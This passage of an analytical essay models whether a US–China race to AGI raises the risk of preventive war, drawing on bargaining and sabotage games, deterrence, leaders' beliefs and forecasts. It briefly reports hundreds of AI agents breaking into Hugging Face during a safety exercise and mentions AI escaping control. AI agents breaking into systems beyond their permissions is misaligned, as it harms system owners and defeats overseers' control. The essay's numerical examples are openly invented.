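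The finding compares two situations without accounting for how likely each is to arise. If an attack is three times as likely when a state is defending a monopoly as when it is trying to prevent one, but the first situation is only a quarter as likely to arise, the first still contributes less to the total risk. Espionage could end any monopoly before its owner can act on it, whereas fear of a rival's monopoly could last for years beforehand.

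### Games of racing and sabotage

The inequality takes the shift in power as given. A second group of models addresses why states would race to produce such a shift. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries and assumes that one of them is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents disasters such as losing control of the AGI, misuse of it to make weapons, or a conflict between great powers.

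Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the expected gain from accelerating while the other country does not. When it exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would do better if neither did. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If *c* is 1, each country expects 6 when neither accelerates and 5 when both do. But a country that accelerates alone expects 6.6, so neither holds back.

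If *c* is 2, accelerating alone brings only 5.6, so neither country wants to abandon mutual restraint. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would still bear the risk and would probably lose the race. Each country will therefore hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries need ways to verify each other's conduct even when both prefer restraint.

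The game then runs over many rounds, with a probability *p* in each round that AGI does not arrive (a different *p* from the one in the inequality). Until AGI arrives, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Cooperation is easier if steady development yields higher returns than racing and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. In the example with *c* = 1, a country gains 0.6 by accelerating alone in the round in which AGI arrives. If countries must fix their pace at the outset and *p* is 90%, an advantage of 0.07 a round from steady development outweighs that gain. If *p* is 50%, the advantage has to be 0.6 a round. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when a preventive attack would be most tempting.

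The countries in this game cannot attack each other, so the game gives no probability of war. Conflict appears only as part of *c*, along with accidents and misuse, and a greater danger of conflict makes restraint more attractive. Governments that foresee the danger may show restraint, but the game leaves out the possibility that one of them responds to a dangerous race by striking first. Abraham and colleagues note that the result could change if the second country benefited from the first one's work or if the countries differed in their payoffs or beliefs. A smaller gap between *A* and *B* would weaken the motive to race. It would also reduce the shift in power, which would weaken the motive for preventive war.

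Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models sabotage as an option for the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but if the game is played once, the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This result holds only if a state does better by sabotaging a rival that leaves it alone than by cooperating, and better by retaliating against sabotage than by tolerating it. If relative position matters little compared with growth, the first condition fails and cooperation can survive.

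Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each makes competition and instability worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support cooperation. Its effect may depend on what carries over between rounds. The threat of future punishment encourages restraint, whereas the chance to weaken a rival permanently rewards whoever strikes first.

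A preemptive option is dangerous when being struck first is much worse than striking first. Suppose a state loses nothing if there is peace, 6 if it strikes first and 10 if it is struck first. It should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60%. A weapon that cut the loss from striking first to 3 would lower that threshold to 30%. Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, so each side's suspicion can increase the other's, even if neither wants a war.

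Cooperation becomes possible again in the final version of Root's model, which includes risks that build up and threaten both sides, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, or AGI that does not do what its developers intended. A large enough shared danger also changes the result in the game by Abraham and colleagues. Both models therefore depend on the size of a danger that nobody has measured and that governments might well disagree about.

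### Whether AGI could shift power far enough

Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House volume challenges the assumption that AGI would cause a large shift in power between nuclear states. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear escalation, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and they would still do so if AGI greatly enlarged a rival's economy.

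Besides the difficulty of finding every submarine and launcher, Fearon argues that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and no chance to rehearse the whole operation. He therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its probability of success. In the earlier example, an attack was worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear escalation was below 3%. If Fearon is right, no leader could have good grounds for being confident that the chance was that low.

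A defender would also have time to respond. Fearon mentions moving missile submarines into large lakes, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them, and smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because of concerns about American missile defence.

Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first doesn't justify a preemptive attack. In the inequality, *q* hardly falls for a state with secure nuclear forces, and *k* remains enormous. He expects AGI to help defenders in conventional war too, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground. States that aren't sure whether an opponent has penetrated their computer networks might even be more reluctant to start a complex operation.

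His case is weaker for the period before countermeasures are in place. He accepts that AGI could improve the odds that a first strike would succeed against forces as they are now deployed, and that the effort to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely but is more worried about mutual fear in an intense crisis. In a commentary, LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if AGI did threaten nuclear deterrence, countries would take high-risk steps to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike, whoever was winning the race. Together, the two arguments suggest that the risk of preventive war depends more on whether states believe their nuclear forces will survive than on who develops AGI first.

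In his chapter in the same volume, Karl Mueller observes that a motive for attack is not enough to start a war, because deterrence also has to fail. China might not even have the motive, since it could let the United States develop AGI first, steal what it could and try to make better use of the technology.

If China or another rival did have a motive to attack, a government could discourage it in three ways, each corresponding to a different part of the inequality. It could make an attack less likely to succeed, for example by hiding, reinforcing or dispersing data centres. It could raise the attacker's costs by threatening to retaliate. Or it could make peace more attractive through reassurance and rewards.

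Mueller sees problems with the first two, protection and retaliation. Protection is expensive even if no attack comes, and it may slow AI development. It also fails to deter attacks that cost almost nothing, because a hacker can try one even when the chance of success is tiny. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which is easy after a missile strike but hard after well-hidden sabotage. A threat to respond in kind may not be enough either, since a state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI projects if it could destroy the leader's. Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's offensive weapons as a form of protection, so protection can itself involve a preventive attack that risks setting off a major war.

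### Restraint and credible promises

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues for reassurance and resilience in place of sabotage threats. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects and would monitor each other's progress. The United States would also invest enough to avoid falling far behind and would make its AI industry and society better able to withstand attacks. Mazarr thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence favours this approach, because peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend resilience and the means to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI development takes.

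Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years of testing and production before many discoveries have any effect. This matches the gradual shift in the bargaining model, in which the declining state never attacks. According to most reports, he adds, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual and do not think a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. But if the shift is gradual, preventive war is unlikely with or without the commitments he proposes. Those commitments are most needed if the shift is faster than he expects, which is also when a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep. Mazarr acknowledges that promises alone would not be strong enough, so his strategy relies mainly on resilience.

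A promise not to attack a rival's AI is not enough, because the rival also needs to know that the leader will not use AGI to destroy it. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two main obstacles to making that assurance credible.

A president could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. But the damage would have to outweigh the gains from dominating a rival, and AI could make those gains enormous. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it had a decisive advantage and then break it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

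The other obstacle is that the leader's intentions may change. In standard models of costly signals, a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. But governments change their personnel and their aims, and overwhelming power might make a government more ambitious. Even a sincere promise today may therefore be weak evidence of how a government will act in five years.

*Demonstrating Restraint* therefore also considers measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its lead. These include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour, designing hardware to keep AI systems from gaining certain abilities, and changing who can authorise their use. More effective measures might depend on technology that does not yet exist. Verification is also difficult. In the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan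 Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between the two, such as watermarks or separate hardware. This could help verify limits on military AI, but an AGI in a civilian laboratory might still alarm a rival.

However, a promise can prevent a war without being fully convincing. The state whose chance of winning will fall from 50% to 30% attacks if war costs less than 4 and it is sure that its rival will exploit the change. If it instead thinks there is an even chance that the rival will go on sharing the prize equally, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (3 − *k*)), or 4.6 − 0.45*k*, when *k* is below 3, and the threshold falls to about 0.7. If it thinks the chance of exploitation is below 28%, it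 does not attack even if war costs nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why uncertainty about American intentions makes restraint easier to demonstrate.

An American promise of restraint can also be easier to believe if the rival expects to catch up in a few years, because the restraint needs to last only until then. Promising restraint conflicts somewhat with Mazarr's strategy, because investment meant to keep the United States from falling behind could look to Beijing like an attempt to gain the advantage that Washington is promising not to use.

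## Modeling what leaders believe about AGI

The fall from 50% to 30% in the bargaining examples is a forecast, and the declining state acts on its leaders' own estimate of it. They cannot observe what a rival's AI will do in three years, so they rely on intelligence reports, advisers who disagree, and their existing views of the technology. Two governments facing the same AI may therefore act differently, and one may attack a project that would never have produced AGI. Mazarr also starts from belief, arguing that a great power that thinks its rival is on the verge of superintelligence may fear subjugation, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

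Actual AI capability still matters because it influences what leaders believe and how well an attack would go. But a model that predicts war directly from AI capability leaves out leaders' decision whether to fight.

### Four combinations of belief and reality

An analyst can sort possible futures by whether AGI is about to shift power decisively and whether the leaders who would lose from the shift expect it.

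Leaders who expect the shift have the motive that the inequality describes whether or not the shift is coming, because they cannot tell the two situations apart. A successful attack would spare them a real loss if the shift is coming, but would prevent nothing if the alarm is false. For example, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to remove weapons that inspectors afterwards did not find.

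In an unnoticed advance, the shift is coming but the leaders don't know it, so they have no motive to attack and may lose their position without a fight. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The risk of preventive war stays low while nobody notices the shift, but leaders who find out late have little time to check the evidence or negotiate. Under shared indifference, no shift is coming and nobody expects one, so AGI gives no one a reason for preventive war.

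The estimate is a sum over these four states. With *r* for reality and *b* for belief:

P(preventive war) = Σ P(*r*, *b*) × P(preventive war | *r*, *b*)

Every figure in the table is invented.

| State | Probability | Chance of preventive war in that state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified alarm | 15% | 8% | 1.20 points |
| False alarm | 20% | 6% | 1.20 points |
| Unnoticed advance | 15% | 1% | 0.15 points |
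| Shared indifference | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.55% |

Nearly half of the total comes from false alarms, futures in which leaders fear a shift that isn't coming. An analyst who considered only real capability would multiply a 30% chance of a shift by a 4.5% chance of war if it comes, report 1.35%, and miss the false alarms. False alarms add nothing to AGI's marginal contribution if leaders in the comparison world are equally alarmed.

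Better intelligence lowers the risk only slightly in this example. If it corrects half of the false alarms and uncovers half of the unnoticed advances, the total falls to 2.48%. The corrections remove 0.6 percentage points, but the discoveries add about 0.5, because leaders who learn of a real shift gain a motive to attack.

The table covers only one government's beliefs. With two governments there are eight combinations, and one alarmed government is enough to start a war. Alarm can also spread between them. If Washington thinks that Beijing expects to be disempowered, Washington has reason to prepare for Chinese sabotage, and Beijing may take those preparations as confirmation that it will be disempowered.

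### How sure leaders must be

Suppose, in the earlier bargaining example, that war costs the declining state 2 and that its leaders fear a fall in their chance of winning from 50% to 30%. Attacking now is worth 5 − 2, or 3. Waiting is worth 1.9 if the fall happens. If it does not, next year's position is still worth 3, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7. Write *c* for the leaders' credence in the fall, meaning the probability they assign to it. They attack if

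3 > 1.9*c* + 3.7(1 − *c*)

which simplifies to *c* > 0.7/1.8, or about 0.39. Leaders who think the fall less likely than not may therefore still attack.

This threshold rises slowly at first as war becomes costlier, from 28% if war costs nothing to 44% if it costs 3, because a costlier war also worsens the bargain the state could get by waiting. It then climbs steeply, to 63% at a cost of 3.5 and 100% at a cost of 4. Above that, even certainty would not justify an attack. The cost of a war between two nuclear powers would normally be far past that point, unless their leaders thought escalation very unlikely or the stakes enormous.

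The analyst does not know the leaders' credence, so it has to be treated as uncertain too. If every value from 0 to 50% seems equally likely, about 22% of that range lies above the 39% threshold, so the chance of an attack is also about 22%.

### The beliefs behind the number

"Taking AGI seriously" involves several beliefs. In the example, power falls as required only if AGI is near, it is decisive, and the rival gets it first. Leaders who put these at 80%, 70% and 60%, each conditional on the ones before, have a credence of about 34% that all three hold. They hold back, although they think each claim more likely than not. If a spy's report raises the last figure to 80%, their credence rises to about 45% and they attack.

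The rival must also intend to exploit its lead. Suppose the leaders see an 80% chance that it does, and expect to be no worse off if the rival leaves its lead unused. The 45% then falls to 36%, back below the threshold. Doubt about whether an attack would work raises the threshold. If the leaders put their chance of winning a war today at 45% instead of 50%, they need a credence of 56% before they attack.

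Different evidence bears on each of these beliefs. Frelinger and Mueller attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, which is a belief about decisiveness. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this belief, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it built its own atomic bomb within four years of the first American one. It also cites market data suggesting that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models, which analysts once estimated at 12 to 14 months, has narrowed to two or three. A government that accepted these arguments would have less reason to fear a rival's AGI, even if it expected AGI soon. But a narrow gap also makes it easier for each side to imagine that the other is about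 to pull ahead.

### Superintelligence as science fiction

Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who have no concrete evidence of superintelligence, and no experience with it, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This may lead states to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control, but it may also make preventive war less likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

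On this view, an intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds if a rival's best AI systems were plainly improving themselves at great speed. Leaders might then risk nuclear war to keep the rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, much as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

A developer could keep such a process secret, and there may be no clear moment when it becomes evident to outsiders. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), allows that AGI's arrival might be neither discrete nor observable. Leaders might then revise their beliefs gradually, or suddenly and for the wrong reason. Rendall and colleagues also think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. If so, the protection that disbelief provides may not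 last.

Their claim about dismissal is a prediction about how policymakers think and is not based on a survey of them. Diplomacy since 2024 is a partial test of it.

### What the governments have said

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. An observer in the room would have had trouble telling whether the Chinese delegates disbelieved the warning or believed it but distrusted the people giving it.

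American officials have changed their minds more than once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes growing concern about AGI among senior Biden officials after the release of ChatGPT. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks with China but found them far more laissez-faire. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release because of what hackers might do with it. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm over Mythos prompted Washington and Beijing to explore an emergency channel. That fits the prediction that visible evidence would move leaders, though they were reacting to the threat of cyberattacks rather than to an intelligence explosion.

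The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry afterwards confirmed an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. At the White House in September, the presidents agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a dialogue about risks and benefits.

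The governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House presented "super intelligence" as a term both leaders had accepted. Days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not show that Washington expects AI to exceed people in every strategically important domain.

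Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover accidents such as an autonomous agent breaking into a foreign computer system or an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as topics for the agenda. In a speech on 10 November 2026, ahead of a further summit in Shenzhen, he added the exchange of methods for testing models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

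So both governments now treat AI as a shared danger. Neither has said that a rival's AGI would be decisive, which is the belief that preventive war requires. The channel could still prevent some false alarms, because a government that noticed something strange could ask about it. But InfoCom reports that the White House statement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

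### Whether Beijing expects AGI

Chinese official documents support opposite readings. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research institute in Washington, argues that AGI is now part of the Chinese state's modernisation plans, citing local programmes since 2020 and targets in the State Council's AI+ action plan of August 2025. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that only American companies are racing to AGI, while China pursues long-term development.

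Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, finds that official texts use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. A Beijing city plan with the term in its title offers ordinary support for computing, data and applications, and doesn't suggest that society is about to be transformed. The number of times such documents mention AGI is therefore weak evidence of what officials expect. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, do talk openly about pursuing AGI.

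Many Chinese specialists doubt the American route to AGI. According to the policy journal American Affairs, advocates of "embodied AI" tend to think that larger language models will not lead to AGI and that machines will have to learn by acting in the physical world, as robots and self-driving cars do. This idea appears in recent national documents, including the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan. But perhaps the most influential view, according to the journal, is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

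A leader who thinks of AI as being like electricity expects its benefits to arrive gradually and reach many countries, and has little reason to bomb a data centre. This is some evidence against the 70% chance Delaney gives, in the IAPS article, that China would expect to be disempowered if the United States alone had ASI. The doubts about language models are less reassuring, because they concern only how AGI will be reached. If an American language model did reach AGI, Chinese leaders who had considered that impossible would have to revise their beliefs very quickly.

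CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and finds a messy mixture of all four. It judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. This seems the fairest summary of the public evidence, though that evidence comes largely from documents and speeches that officials wrote for other purposes.

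### Rhetoric and revealed belief

A public statement is evidence of belief only if leaders would have been less likely to make it without the belief. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is also a convenient argument against regulation, so he might use it without believing it. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors, including the technology industry, constructed nearly all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Chinese leaders also have motives for what they say publicly, since a government that feared American AGI might hide its fear while it prepared to sabotage the American project.

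Spending might be better evidence of leaders' beliefs than speech, because it costs more. When Brookings published *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and they have raised their plans since. But these companies can justify the spending by expected profits, without any view about military dominance. It is much clearer evidence of what American executives and investors believe than of what the president believes.

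Government controls are more direct evidence of what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that computing power would soon determine who rules the world would be unlikely to sell it to its main rival. The sales could also reflect lobbying, or a hope of keeping Chinese firms dependent on American chips, so they are evidence against a firm belief in AGI among US leaders but don't rule it out.

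Military plans would be the best evidence of what leaders believe about AGI, but governments keep them secret. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. These proposals show that analysts close to government consider the problem real, but not that either government has a plan.

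Leaders' restraint might also be evidence of what they believe about AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead in AI had not destabilised US-China relations more. Krejsa suggested that if Xi Jinping believed what American AI companies say about transforming the economy, he ought to find that lead nearly intolerable. Rinehart takes the question as a sign of how differently the two countries think about AI.

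Restraint has other explanations, however. Xi might believe the companies and expect China to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can. Xi might also think that an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war. Restraint is therefore weak evidence that Chinese leaders are not alarmed, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that they are alarmed, and a 20% chance that alarmed leaders would have done something visible by now. Seeing nothing lowers the chance that they are alarmed to about 26%.

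### Whether to warn leaders

If believing that AGI will be decisive can cause a war, people who warn governments about AGI may be adding to the risk. Clark describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. If RAND's findings are right, informing leaders thoroughly could make them more dangerous, but the alternative is to say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the claim that it is already racing becomes widely accepted.

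*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small experiment with 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The researcher randomly assigned about half of them to imagine being the US president. In the scenario, a Chinese AI has begun improving itself rapidly, and China will give it control of the country's systems, including the military, within days or weeks. No further reliable intelligence will arrive in time, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend a military strike. These participants decided whether to authorise the strike, and then all 42 estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years.

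| Form of cooperation | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

In a combined test, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.040). But participants estimated how likely cooperation was rather than saying whether they supported it, and they did so right after reading the scenario. Forum readers who already think about AI risk may also react differently from officials who do not.

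The scenario made cooperation seem more likely, but 38% of those who read it authorised the strike. If there were 21 readers, that is eight people, and the true share among similar readers could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 62%. Before answering, all participants heard that every adviser favoured a strike, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the advice.

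One argument for warning leaders about AGI is that they may learn about it anyway, because companies publish their results, AI agents break into other people's computers, and spies report what they find. A government that first takes AGI seriously in the middle of a crisis will have no agreed communication channel and little time to test what its advisers tell it. Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that long ambiguity invites miscalculation, which is another reason to tell leaders more. The alarm over Mythos also led to talks.

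The content of a warning probably matters more than its volume. Telling both governments that neither might be able to control a superintelligence gives them a common interest, as in the version of Root's model where shared danger makes cooperation possible again. But telling them that the winner will rule the world strengthens the belief that leads to attack. A warning can combine both messages, in which case officials may remember only the one that suits them. For example, according to a text on the site of Tsinghua CISS, an international-security centre in Beijing, no major power wants to fall behind, yet some of the gravest risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone.

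The effect of warnings also depends on how the rival responds to them. In the earlier calculation, leaders' credence could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and the chance of an attack was 22%. If warnings raise the whole range by ten points, the chance rises to 42%. But if the rival also uses the warnings to make itself harder to attack, so that the leaders put their chance of winning today at 45% instead of 50%, their threshold for attacking rises to 56% and the chance of an attack falls to 9%.

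## Conditioning on when AGI arrives and how fast it improves

Leaders who fear a rival's AGI have most reason to act in the last few years before it arrives, while they can still stop it. A constant risk multiplier hides such a peak, but an analyst can model it by conditioning on arrival dates. The analyst lists possible dates and gives each a weight, which is the probability that AGI arrives then. For each date, the years before, around and after arrival have their own hazard rates, and the sum of those rates gives the probability of war if that date is right. The last step is a weighted average:

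P(war) = Σ *w*(*d*) × [1 − exp(−*H*(*d*))]

Here *w*(*d*) is the weight on date *d*, and *H*(*d*) is the sum of the yearly hazard rates over the whole period if AGI arrives on that date. One of the "dates" has to be "too late to affect this period", so that the weights add up to 100%.

### Two arrival dates, one probability

Suppose an analyst studies the ten years from 2027 to 2036. The hazard rate without AI is 0.9% a year, and it quadruples to 3.6% in the two years before AGI arrives. (Every hazard rate in this example is invented.)

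If AGI arrives at the end of 2028 and the rate then returns to normal, the period has two years at 3.6% and eight at 0.9%. These add up to 14.4%, which gives a 13.4% chance of war. If AGI arrives at the end of 2032, the dangerous years are 2031 and 2032, but the sum and the chance of war are the same. Without AGI, the chance of war is 8.6%, so arrival on either date adds 4.8 percentage points. Even AGI that arrives shortly after the period, at the end of 2037, would raise the chance of war to 11.0%, because it would make 2036 dangerous.

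The arrival date starts to matter if AGI changes the risk of war after it arrives. Suppose it cuts the later rate to a quarter of normal, perhaps because one state is too strong to challenge or because AI makes treaties easy to verify. Arrival at the end of 2028 then gives an 8.6% chance of war, the same as without AGI, and arrival at the end of 2032 gives 11.0%. The two dangerous years add 5.4 points to the sum of the yearly rates and each calm year subtracts 0.675, so it takes eight calm years to cancel them. The 2028 arrival leaves eight years, and the 2032 arrival leaves only four.

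If the rate instead settles at twice its normal level, because several states have powerful weapons that nobody has learned to manage, early arrival is worse. The chance of war is 19.4% if AGI arrives in 2028 and 16.5% if it arrives in 2032.

The choice of horizon can reverse the sign of AGI's effect. In the case where AGI calms the world, extending the period to 2046 gives a 16.5% chance of war without AGI, 10.6% if it arrives in 2028 and 13.0% if it arrives in 2032, so AGI now lowers the risk on both dates. Over 2027 and 2028 alone, the chance of war depends almost entirely on the arrival date: it is 6.9% if AGI is due at the end of 2028 and 1.8% if it is due in 2032. An analyst who reports a single ten-year figure should therefore state what kind of world they assume after AGI, because that input probably has the least evidence behind it.

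### When forecasters expect AGI

Published forecasts range from 2027 to about 2050, partly because they refer to different achievements. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

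In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier and changed their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had been extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length an Automated Coder would have to handle. They therefore also began using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers at those companies.

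The group now forecasts much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI probably accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times the old pace, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

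Other writers are more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to forecasts built on benchmarks because, he argues, data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real research tasks than the benchmarks suggest. He also argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems can reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

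In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters. Such an AI is a single system that passes a set of tests including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The median for a general AI, which must also be able to assemble a model car, was November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. In August 2025, that median was August 2033.

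In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected dates have moved much closer in recent years, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts underestimated progress, and the general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it even more. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to give the most distant AGI dates less weight, but 18 months of fast progress can't show whether the last obstacles to AGI will take two years or twenty to overcome.

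An analyst should choose the milestone that matters for the route to war being modelled. A preventive attack depends on when a rival could suddenly pull ahead, so the date of automated AI research is probably more relevant than the date when a robot can build a model car. Leaders might also react to a government programme rather than to any technical milestone. The median Metaculus forecast for the launch of a project to build AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes is February 2028, though only 91 people have forecast it. If this forecast and the general AI forecast are both right, open competition between states could begin nearly three years before AGI, so a two-year window of danger may be too short.

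### From forecasts to weights

The Metaculus forecast for general AI can supply weights for the example. Half of its probability falls before November 2030, about a quarter between then and October 2036, and a quarter later. In a model with only two arrival dates, this is roughly 50% on the end of 2028, 25% on the end of 2032 and 25% on "too late to affect this period". The last column of the table uses invented weights of 5%, 10% and 85% for someone who expects AGI much later.

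| Yearly hazard rate after AGI (invented) | War by 2036 if AGI arrives in 2028 | War by 2036 if AGI arrives in 2032 | Average, Metaculus weights | Average, later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225% | 8.6% | 11.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| 0.9% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| 1.8% | 19.4% | 16.5% | 16.0% | 9.9% |

With the Metaculus weights, AGI adds between 0.6 and 7.4 percentage points to the 8.6% for no AGI, depending only on what the world is like afterwards. With the later weights, it adds between 0.2 and 1.3 points. Whether AGI arrives within the period therefore matters a great deal, and more than whether it arrives in 2028 or 2032, which makes no difference in the middle row.

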